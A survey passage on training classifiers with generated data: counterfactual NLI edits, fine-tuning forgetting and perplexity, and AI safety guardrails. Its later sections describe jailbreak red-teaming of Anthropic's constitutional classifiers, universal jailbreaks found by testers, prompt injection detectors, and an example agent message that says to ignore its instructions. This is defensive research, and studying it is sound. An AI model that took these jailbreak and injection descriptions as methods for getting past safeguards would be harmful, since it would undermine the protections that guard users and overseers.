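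They prove this for a simple linear model. Under their assumptions, training with edits is worse than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the legitimate signal. They also test it on counterfactual pairs that people made from SNLI. Each training set has 1,400 examples, half of them edits of a single type. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa on several types of edit.

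| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on either type of edit in the table helped on tests of that type and hurt on the other three. A broader type, in which editors replaced short phrases, did better, beating ordinary pairs on replaced and inserted words but not on changed numbers or negations. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the researchers mixed more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Beyond about 2,000 examples, however, ordinary SNLI pairs gave better accuracy on MNLI than the same number of human counterfactuals, presumably because editors kept making the same few kinds of change. Huang, Liu and Bowman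 had reached a similar conclusion in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), and also found that the edited pairs could make models less robust to challenge examples.

The human edits strengthened shortcuts they were meant to weaken. Editors often produced contradictions by adding a negation, so negation words predicted contradiction more strongly in the counterfactual data than in ordinary SNLI. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the counterfactuals and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. High word overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment.

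Joshi and He suggested using a generator to make the edits more varied, and DISCO's results support this. DISCO's filter for negation words also addresses one of the problems Joshi and He found. Its edits score low on repetitiveness, but that score mostly measures wording. Chen and colleagues did not train on some types of edit and test on others, which would answer the objection.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out when neutralizing one shortcut hurts. To neutralize a shortcut means to train on edits that make it unrelated to the label. In Alavi's simplified model, a classifier adds up the influence of the real content and of every shortcut that is still active, and it gets an example right if the following margin is positive:

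$$M = s_c+\sum_{\text{agree}} s_j-\sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j$$

The strength of the real content is *s_c*, and each *s_j* is the strength of a shortcut that points toward or away from the right label. Suppose that the meaning of an NLI pair has strength 2, word overlap 2.5 and negation words 1. A contradiction that repeats most of the premise and adds "not" has a margin of 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the classifier gets it right. If the developer neutralizes only the negation shortcut, that shortcut no longer offsets the overlap shortcut, so the margin falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the classifier gets the example wrong.

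The worst case still improves, with the margin rising from −1.5 to −0.5 when both shortcuts point to the wrong label. Alavi proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst group of examples never falls as the developer neutralizes more shortcuts. It is also enough to neutralize the strongest shortcuts until the real content outweighs the rest. A developer who follows only the average, or only the test for the shortcut just treated, would see neither effect clearly.

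Most of Alavi's experiments used images. In one, a classifier identified birds from photographs in which the background and a watermark both correlated with the correct label. Neutralizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images with a misleading watermark, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Neutralizing both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

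Wrong labels are more harmful in edits of this kind than in ordinary examples. When 5% of the edited images contained a different bird but kept the old label, and only the background had been neutralized, accuracy on the worst group dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%. Such an image teaches the classifier to ignore the bird and rely on the watermark. Annotators did not give the intended label to about 17% of DISCO's sampled edits. Some of those disagreements may be matters of opinion, and text classifiers may tolerate wrong labels better, but the image result is a reason to check counterfactual pairs more thoroughly than ordinary ones.

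### Newer pipelines

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, repeated the approach with newer generators. Román Jaimes first found the word pairs in SNLI that best predict a label, such as "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then changed the label of such examples by editing only the premise, so that "nobody is" occurred equally often with two labels. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results, and only examples approved unanimously were kept.

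Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small encoder, ELECTRA-Small, on 14,631 original examples and their edited versions. Each epoch also included 29,262 newly sampled random SNLI pairs so that the classifier would not forget ordinary examples. The classifier got both examples right in 81.0% of counterfactual pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The test pairs were made from SNLI's validation set by the same method and targeted many of the same phrases. The gain therefore shows that the classifier learned this type of edit, but it is weak evidence about performance on text from other sources.

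In *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model makes larger changes. It breaks a text into short subject-predicate-object statements and rewrites those that determine the label. It keeps the statements containing suspected shortcut words, shuffles or drops some of the others, and composes a new text. Jin and colleagues argue that minimal edits are too alike and can cause overfitting.

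They also found that classifiers rely on different words. For each text, they listed the five words that mattered most to each of four models. By one common measure of importance, all four lists shared a word for only 27% of short film-review sentences and 9% of long reviews. Counterfactuals aimed at one classifier's shortcuts may therefore miss another's, so CoBA treats a word as legitimate only if most of several classifiers rely on it. A shortcut that all of them share, such as "not" in contradictions, would count as legitimate unless the developer lists it as a shortcut by hand.

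Alavi's one experiment on text suggests that covering many shortcuts matters more than choosing the right ones. Training on MNLI alone gave 59.0% on HANS. Adding rewrites from 12 families without selecting among them gave 64.7%, while three methods that selected rewrites for the classifier's apparent weaknesses gave 62.3% to 62.8%. The method that searched for shortcuts in the classifier's mistakes found only features of style and missed the word overlap that HANS tests.

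## Fine-tuning experiments on how predictable the training text is

So far, robustness has meant accuracy on unfamiliar inputs for a single task. When the classifier is itself a large language model, robustness also means avoiding *catastrophic forgetting*, in which fine-tuning on one task damages the model's other abilities. Forgetting rarely matters for a small encoder that only sorts mail, but a fine-tuned language model may still have to follow instructions or write code. Forgetting can also hurt the task the developer cares about. For example, fine-tuning on photo-caption pairs made GPT-4o-mini worse at harder NLI pairs.

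Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, found that a language model forgets much less when it trains on answers it wrote itself than on answers written by people. They attribute the difference to how predictable the text is to the model.

### Perplexity

The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. If *p_i* is the probability it gives to token *i* of a text, given the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text of *N* tokens is

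$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

The perplexity of a single token is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it, so tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have perplexities of 1.11, 2 and 10. If these three tokens make up a short answer, their log probabilities are −0.105, −0.693 and −2.303, with a mean of −1.034, so the answer's perplexity is exp(1.034), or 2.81. If the last token had a probability of 0.8 instead, the perplexity would be 1.41, so one surprising token can double the perplexity of a short text. The minimum is 1, for a text the model predicts perfectly.

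Fine-tuning on written answers minimizes the same average of −log *p*, so a text with high perplexity starts with a high loss. As with class labels, the tokens to which the model gives a low probability change its weights the most.

### Human solutions and the model's own

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from 2024, on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with 374 for training. In one condition, the model trained on the human solutions. In another, it trained on its own rephrasings of those solutions. In a third, it wrote 32 solutions to each problem and trained on the most predictable one that passed the problem's tests. Only 213 problems had a solution that passed.

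They then tested the model on MBPP and on four tasks it had not trained on: competition mathematics, school science questions, database queries and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The last column below shows the average relative change on those four tasks.

| Training solutions | Perplexity | MBPP | GSM8K | Change on the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 59.3% | 72.6% | |
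| Human | 4.83 | 57.9% | 18.5% | −34.7% |
| Human, rephrased by the model | 1.69 | 54.1% | 72.4% | −5.3% |
| Written by the model and filtered | 1.16 | 61.6% | 78.4% | +3.1% |
| Human, unpredictable tokens masked | | 61.1% | 75.4% | −0.2% |

More than half of the 34.7% loss comes from GSM8K, where the model trained on human solutions kept a quarter of its original score. Some of the published averages do not match the published scores. For the last row, the scores imply a gain of 1.9% instead of a loss of 0.2%, but either change is much smaller than the loss from unmasked human solutions.

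Not every model forgot this much. Of the five that Wu and colleagues trained on the human MBPP solutions, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B did better on average on the other tasks after ordinary fine-tuning than before it.

### What masking shows about the cause

The model's own solutions differ from the human ones in many ways besides predictability. They have a different style and cover only problems the model could already solve. The comparison therefore can't show which difference prevented the forgetting.

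The last row of the table comes closer to doing so. Wu and colleagues kept the human solutions to all the problems, ran the original model over them once, and left every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) out of the loss. The model still read these tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. This *selective token masking* excluded 20% to 24% of the tokens and prevented almost all of the forgetting. The author, the problems and the wording were unchanged, so the forgetting must have come mostly from training on the unpredictable tokens. Masking also took only 4.5 minutes of computing time, compared with nearly 17 hours to generate and filter the model's own solutions.

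Masking tokens of any kind could also reduce forgetting, so the researchers tried masking a random quarter of them, and the most predictable quarter. Llama lost 40.4% on the other tasks with random masking and 33.0% with the predictable tokens masked, about as much as with no masking. The results are less clear for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, which lost 38.2% with no masking, about 8% with either control, and nothing when the unpredictable tokens were masked.

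How much training changed the model's weights explains much of the forgetting, but not all of it. Human solutions moved Llama's weights by 17.75 on a standard measure of distance, the model's own solutions by 6.53, and masked human solutions, which caused little forgetting, by only 0.55. Wu and colleagues also trained on unmasked human solutions while using dropout and weight decay, two common ways to restrain training, to keep the weight change similarly small. Performance on the other tasks still fell by 3.5% to 11.2%.

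The models also learned little that was new in this experiment. The masked model solved 231 of the 378 MBPP test problems, compared with 224 for the original model and 219 for the one trained on unmasked human solutions. Another restrained model, whose weights changed by an amount that rounded to zero, gained nearly as much as the masked one. These differences are probably noise, so the results are much better evidence about keeping old abilities than about acquiring new ones.

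The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. When it was 200 times smaller, ordinary training on the human solutions lowered performance on the other tasks by only 1.6%, and MBPP accuracy rose slightly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, reached a similar conclusion on medical calculations and product classification, and suggest that large learning rates caused much of the severe forgetting in earlier studies.

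The correctness of the solutions had a separate effect from their predictability. When Llama trained only on its own wrong solutions, its MBPP score fell to 56.1%, but its GSM8K score was 77.0%, above the original model's. Training on predictable text can preserve a model's other abilities while teaching it the task badly.

### Earlier evidence on familiar answers

Ren, Wu and Liu proposed in 2024 that models learn better from text they find predictable, which they called "familiar". In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,000 algebra problems with answers written by either humans or GPT-4.

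| Training answers | Algebra | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 41.3% |
| Human | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4 | 30.2% | 55.3% |

Training Mistral on the human answers improved its algebra only a little and lowered its score on word problems by 15 points, while training on GPT-4's answers improved both. Llama 2 13B showed no such benefit on word problems after training on algebra. But training it on human explanations of common-sense questions lowered its GSM8K score from 35.0% to 13.2%, while training on GPT-4's explanations raised it to 37.9%.

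Training on more detailed answers didn't improve algebra accuracy further. GPT-4's algebra answers were twice as long as the human ones, so the extra detail might have explained the gain, but training on even longer step-by-step answers from GPT-4 gave only 23.9%.

To isolate the effect of familiarity, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by their perplexity to Mistral. Training on the more predictable set gave 30.3% on algebra, and training on the less predictable set gave 23.1%. The gap may not be due to familiarity alone. When they repeated the test with Claude's answers, the scores for the predictable set were identical to those for the original answers, so the test probably compared originals with paraphrases. Paraphrasing may have introduced mistakes as well as unfamiliar wording. Masking avoids this problem because it doesn't change the text.

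They also had the smaller model draft each answer and GPT-4 correct only the errors. These answers were more predictable to Mistral than answers GPT-4 wrote itself and about as useful for training, although they were shorter. A developer could use this method when the model is too weak to produce enough correct answers by itself.

### Where the explanation fails

Later studies found that generated answers don't reliably prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), models with 1 to 8 billion parameters still lost accuracy on other tasks after training on their own correct answers. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced this forgetting considerably, presumably because a model's earlier answers become less typical of it as training changes it. The study used a default learning rate five times the one Wu and colleagues used and didn't select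 the most predictable of many correct answers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Answers from a stronger model can also cause forgetting. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers written by a much larger model from the same family. Its average on three general tests fell from 81.1 to 76.5. They argue that perplexity does not distinguish between two kinds of token. A token with probability 0.01 has a perplexity of 100 whether the model gives 0.95 to some other token or spreads its probability over hundreds. Training has to overturn a confident prediction only in the first case. Giving less weight to tokens where the model was confident reduced the drop on the general tests to 1.0 point, and mathematics scores improved about as much as with ordinary training.

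That refinement doesn't cover every case. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million pairs of Spanish and English sentences, and its average on general tests fell from 66.8 to 55.8. Yet fewer than one token per batch was both improbable and in a place where the model was confident of a different token. They also tried masking the 25% of tokens that the original model found least predictable. The model then learned less about translation and forgot more than with ordinary training, averaging 53.0 on the general tests. On a smaller model, masking had reduced forgetting but made translation worse.

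Masking is least suitable when the unpredictable tokens contain what the model is supposed to learn. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors, whose names and birthplaces no model could predict.

| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on general tests, in points |
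|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Selective token masking | 53.8% | +0.6 |
| Smaller learning rate throughout | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Smaller steps only while the loss is high | 83.3% | +0.1 |

Masking prevented forgetting because it prevented almost all learning. In the last row, the researchers divided the learning rate by the square root of the recent loss, so training took small steps on surprising batches and larger ones later. The model trained on every unpredictable token with no measurable forgetting. This suggests that unpredictable tokens cause forgetting mainly through large updates, which a developer can limit without discarding the tokens. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) goes further and gives these tokens extra weight, on the grounds that they show what the model doesn't know.

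### From written answers to class labels

These results appear to conflict with the finding that harder generated pairs can improve a classifier on hard out-of-distribution tests. If surprising training text harms a classifier, harder examples should harm it more.

Both findings can be true partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Wu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on programming could still do mathematics, while the NLI experiments tested whether a model trained on easy pairs could label harder pairs. The same training set could make a model better at difficult NLI and worse at mathematics.

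A problem's difficulty is also different from the predictability of its answer. A difficult NLI pair still has one of only three one-word answers, while an easy programming problem can have a human solution full of unusual variable names to which the model assigns low probability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how perplexity changes with difficulty. None of these experiments varied the two independently, so how they interact is unknown.

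A classifier that outputs only a label has few unpredictable tokens to learn from. Lin and colleagues tested this by training language models to sort pairs of shopping queries and products into four classes. Only the smallest learning rates kept general abilities intact when the training answers contained reasoning followed by the label, but a rate five times higher was about as safe when they contained the label alone. Their theory predicts that the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of improbable tokens per example, so an answer with 25 such tokens would allow a step one fifth as large as an answer with one. Training on labels should therefore cause less forgetting than Wu and colleagues found when training on whole programs. For an encoder such as RoBERTa, the loss doesn't include the perplexity of the input text.

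Selective token masking would be a poor choice for a classifier, because if the whole answer is one token, masking it discards the example. A threshold of 2.5 would remove every NLI pair where the model gave the right label a probability below 0.4, including most of the pairs it gets wrong. The gain that Stacey and colleagues got from uncertain pairs depended on misclassified pairs like these.

A developer who wants to train on hard examples while keeping the model's general abilities intact can mix in text that exercises those abilities. This method, called *replay*, normally requires the model's original training data, which few developers have. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model itself works as well as that data and allows a high learning rate without much forgetting.

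However, replay may protect only what it covers. When Scholz and colleagues mixed in 800 general examples and 800 that asked for a particular grammatical gender, the translation model followed those gender requests 78% of the time, compared with 18% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it became slightly worse at following requests for a formal or informal tone. Examples of tone requests also didn't help when they were worded differently from the test prompts.

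## Safety and abuse classifiers trained on generated examples

Developers of chatbots and online platforms use classifiers to catch dangerous requests, abusive messages and harmful answers. Real examples are often hard to get because they may be rare, private or upsetting to label, and some kinds of misuse may not have happened yet. A language model can write examples from a description alone, so several companies now train safety classifiers largely on generated text.

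Published tests of safety and abuse classifiers trained on generated examples mostly measure whole systems. A system's result also depends on the classifier's size, the threshold for blocking and the filters around the classifier, so a good result doesn't show that the generated data was responsible. Only a few studies changed the generated data and kept the rest fixed.

### Turning written rules into training data

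A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a language model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer at any point.

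Both learn from a *constitution*, a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring and producing restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry and common medicines. It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing, because this classifier should react only to chemical weapons. The researchers turn the lists into training data in four steps:

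1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes refusals, which even a model without safety training sometimes writes.
3. The researchers translate and paraphrase the texts and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the same content appears in many forms.
4. They add a pool of ordinary harmless text that does not come from users' conversations.

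To cover a new threat, the developers edit the lists and run the steps again.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They looked for a *universal* jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer all ten test questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Nine reports showed more than six answers with at least that much detail, but none showed more than five in full detail.

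The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to use. A classifier that refused everything would have passed the red-teaming test, so the result means little without the refusal rate.

The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of harmless content, more training data and more styles of rewriting. With these classifiers, the model refused over 95% of automatically assembled jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. False alarms were more common on topics close to chemical weapons. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

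The test included 5,681 attempts written in styles absent from the training data. These were out-of-distribution for the classifier that reads prompts, but not clearly so for the one that reads answers, which did better on them than on familiar styles. The researchers chose the blocking thresholds based on performance on their jailbreak dataset, which may inflate the 95% figure.

The trained classifiers beat prompting in this study, though they did not on the harder NLI sets. The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same job with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, or with 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers, which started from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attempts, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

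### Later versions of the system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's older design with three newer ones. The first uses a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, since an answer can look harmless out of context. The second screens everything with a small classifier and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The third, the production system, does the first screening with a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and uses almost no compute.

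In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
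| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier (production) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in compute is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found few vulnerabilities. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the test questions and payments partway through. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small and a larger classifier, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

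Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture seems to explain little of the drop. The 0.05% also includes justified refusals, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is lower.

All four classifiers learned from data generated in much the same way, so the differences between them mostly reflect their designs. The probe needed only about a quarter of the data, and more examples didn't improve it. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues found that their fine-tuned language models kept improving with more data and with more styles of rewriting.

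### Harmless examples close to the boundary

The clearest evidence about the effect of the generated data comes from the harmless examples. Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list, but kept the ordinary harmless text. Robustness was over 40% higher with the generated harmless examples than without them.

Training on harmless examples can help a classifier catch harmful ones because the developer has to set a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Suppose a classifier scores school chemistry questions at 0.7 and a disguised harmful request at 0.6. A threshold low enough to catch the request would also block the school questions. If training on harmless examples lowers the questions' score to 0.2 and the request still scores 0.6, the developer can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the request.

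The researchers also removed one kind of negative example at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful text on other subjects. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the one that reads answers. Because these experiments changed the amount and balance of the training data as well as its content, exactly how much each kind contributes is unclear.

Training examples too close to the boundary between harmful and harmless can make a classifier worse. For the prototype, a language model also wrote new jailbreak attempts and benign counterparts, and adding this data improved the classifiers. The researchers left it out of the later version because the benign examples were similar enough to the harmful categories to make the labels noisy. A *hard negative*, a harmless example written to look like a harmful one, therefore helps only if a careful reader can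 clearly see that it is harmless.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) based a whole dataset on hard negatives in *SingGuard-NSFA*. Their guardrail, from the Chinese company Ant Group, protects AI agents, which can run code and use other software, from requests such as attempts to steal data. They defined 185 kinds of risk, 160 for requests and 25 for answers. They gave each definition to 74 open language models and asked for pairs of one risky text and one harmless text with similar wording. For example, one risky message tells an agent to ignore its instructions, and its harmless partner begins "Please ignore my previous question" and then changes the subject. As with counterfactual pairs in NLI, the shared wording can't predict the label.

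A second model labelled every text, and the researchers discarded those whose label differed from the generator's. They removed near-duplicates within the risky texts and within the harmless ones, but not across the two groups, because that would have deleted the most useful pairs. They used the remaining risky texts as examples for another round of generation, keeping equal numbers from each generator so that no single model's patterns dominated. After the texts were translated into 132 other languages, a larger model checked all the labels again. This left about 935,000 requests and 274,000 answers.

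The researchers fine-tuned four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on this data. The table compares the largest with the best of ten existing guardrails on each test.

| Test set | SingGuard-NSFA, 9B (F1) | Best existing guardrail (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, built by the same team | 97.0 | 84.8 |
| Answers, built by the same team | 98.3 | 91.3 |
| Requests adapted from five public benchmarks | 91.3 | 84.7 |

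The lead on requests shrinks from 12 points to under 7 on the outside data. The same team wrote the risk definitions, training data and first two test sets, which the paper warns may inflate the results. The published precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 4% of the harmless requests in the team's own test set and about a third of those in the outside one. Some of the flags on the outside set may be correct, because the researchers had chosen its texts as risky before a vote of seven language models labelled about a third of the final set harmless.

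None of the paper's experiments removes the hard negatives, so their contribution is unknown. In the most informative experiment, the researchers kept Meta's guardrail Llama Guard 3 unchanged and trained small classification layers on top of it with the generated data. Its F1 rose from 67.7 to 85.2 on the team's own requests, but only from 82.3 to 85.3 on outside requests, where precision fell. Much of what the layers learned was probably the team's own definition of risk, which is more useful to developers who share that definition.

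### Cleaning and adversarial training

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple tested how much generated data adds to existing safety datasets, using a classifier with only 300 million parameters. They had language models paraphrase existing prompts and write new ones, half safe and half unsafe. ToxicChat contains real users' prompts to a chatbot, and WildGuard is another safety dataset. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures a classifier's performance across all decision thresholds, while F1 measures it at one.

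| Training data | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.492 | 0.442 | 0.829 |
| With 100,000 generated prompts | 0.589 | 0.666 | 0.776 |
| With 200,000 | 0.581 | 0.644 | 0.813 |
| With 500,000 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.796 |
| With 1 million | 0.554 | 0.565 | 0.855 |

Ilin and colleagues describe the effect of generated prompts on ToxicChat as limited. The first 100,000 prompts raised F1 by 10 points, but adding more lowered it, and every score stayed below the best earlier system's 0.669. This fits the theory that beyond some point, more generated data adds bias without reducing error.

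Cleaning the training data helped more than adding generated examples. One method removed examples on which the classifier's loss stayed high throughout training, assuming that many were mislabelled. Without any generated data, this raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.492 to 0.589, but AUPR fell slightly, so the F1 gain may have come from a better cut-off rather than a better ranking of examples. Another method kept only generated prompts whose embeddings were close to those of real ToxicChat examples of the same class. F1 was 0.77 with the filtered prompts and 0.55 with the million unfiltered ones. Because the filter selected for similarity to ToxicChat, this result shows better adaptation to a known target but is little evidence of robustness to unknown ones.

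The researchers then tried *adversarial training*, in which a generator learns to write examples that are difficult for the classifier. They started with a classifier trained on three cleaned datasets, including ToxicChat's own training set. They first fine-tuned the generator on hard examples, leaving out the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors. Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for prompts on which the classifier had a high loss. At each stage, they trained the classifier on 10,000 new prompts.

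| Training stage | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned datasets | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| After fine-tuning the generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator improved the classifier's ranking of prompts but lowered its F1 on ToxicChat. F1 rose by 2 to 4 points on the three other test sets. Reinforcement learning gave no further improvement, and a second round clearly made the results worse. The researchers read the generated prompts and found that the generator had learned to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. Mislabeled prompts produce a high loss, which the generator was rewarded for. Rewarding difficulty without checking the labels therefore produced the same label noise as selecting hard NLI pairs does.

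### Comparing two ways to generate the same data

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested generated data more directly by building guardrails for two applications at the bank JPMorgan Chase. One guardrail detects prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions, in a search tool for financial reports. The other detects off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot. The applications' logs contained real harmless queries, but unsafe queries were scarce, so a language model wrote the unsafe ones.

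If every safe example is real and every unsafe one is generated, the classifier can learn to recognize generated text instead of unsafe requests. To make the generated queries more like real ones, the researchers gave a second language model pairs of one real and one generated query, and had it guess which was which and explain why. A third model used the explanations to improve the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeated. The researchers kept the second model's prompt fixed because, when they let it change too, it drifted towards separating safe from harmful queries instead of real from generated ones.

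They then trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on data from this process and on the same amount of data from a single unrefined prompt. The test sets contained only real queries with human labels.

| Guardrail | Training data | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Refined prompt | 0.92 | 95% |
| Prompt injection | Single prompt | 0.86 | 92% |
| Off-topic questions | Refined prompt | 0.66 | 76% |
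| Off-topic questions | Single prompt | 0.45 | 73% |

Because the classifier and the amount of data were fixed, the difference must come from the generated queries or from random variation between runs. The prompt injection result is stronger, and it also beats the 0.73 scored by GPT-5.2 with a written prompt. The off-topic guardrail is less impressive than its gain suggests, because safe questions make up 77% of its test set and a classifier that never flagged anything would be slightly more accurate than the guardrail. The test set also has only 46 off-topic questions.

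### Generated and human messages in cyberbullying detection

Messages between children are private, and labelling abuse can distress the people who do it. *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan et al., 2025) therefore tested whether generated conversations could replace human ones in training a cyberbullying classifier. The human data was 2,192 WhatsApp messages, 30% of which linguists had labelled harmful. Students wrote them while playing assigned roles, such as bully or victim, in four invented situations, so even the "authentic" data is simulated.

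The researchers gave the same situations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Grok 2, which wrote conversations, and then had language models label each message.

| | Human | Llama 3 | GPT-4 | Grok 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 29.5% | 17.2% | 6.6% | 65.3% |
| Words per message | 7.0 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Distinct words per 1,000 | 322 | 237 | 297 | 218 |

The share of harmful messages varied tenfold depending on the generator. At GPT-4's rate, a developer would need to generate about 6,000 messages to get as many harmful ones as the 1,314 human training messages contain. All three generators also used a less varied vocabulary than the students.

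Despite these differences, classifiers trained only on generated data came close to the accuracy of one trained on human data. Adding generated messages to the human ones improved accuracy with all three generators. The test messages came from the same role-play exercise as the human training messages, and the prompts described the same four situations. The results therefore measure in-distribution accuracy and don't show whether such a classifier would recognize real bullying between children.

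### Stand-ins for unfamiliar text

Developers can also use generated text to train an *out-of-distribution detector*, which decides whether an input is too different from a classifier's training data for the classifier's label to be trustworthy. Training a detector normally requires examples of unfamiliar text, which the developer may not have. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 70B to write them. For domains far from the training data, such as mathematics problems, the model first wrote a few examples and then imitated them. For domains closer to the training data, the prompt included examples of the familiar text.

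They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to label each input as acceptable, harmful or unfamiliar. The table shows how many unfamiliar texts each detector misclassified as familiar when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar texts, so lower is better. The last column shows the best of four methods that use only an ordinary classifier's confidence or internal signals.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Trained on real unfamiliar text | Trained on generated stand-ins | No unfamiliar text |
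|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Mathematics problems | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Online comments | Programming problems | 0% | 0% | 80.8% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 0.1% | 10.2% | 61.9% |
| Online comments | Machine-written hate speech | 4.8% | 12.7% | 83.8% |
| Unethical behaviour | Mathematics problems | 0.2% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Unethical behaviour | Programming problems | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
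| Unethical behaviour | Two other categories of harm | 22.0% | 55.8% | 89.7% |
| Unethical behaviour | Two further categories of harm | 50.6% | 66.4% | 91.7% |

(The "unethical behaviour" rows use chatbot conversations from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.)

The generated examples worked as well as real text for distant domains, where almost any sample of mathematics shows the difference. For nearby domains, they were much better than nothing but worse than real text. The comparison isolates the effect of the generated data well, because the classifier and the amount of data were nearly the same in both conditions.

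However, the researchers generated separate stand-ins for each kind of unfamiliar text in the test, so they knew in advance what the detector would face. In one exception, a detector trained on stand-ins for hate speech and mathematics made no errors on programming problems, which it had never seen. The researchers report no equivalent test with an unseen nearby domain, which would be harder.

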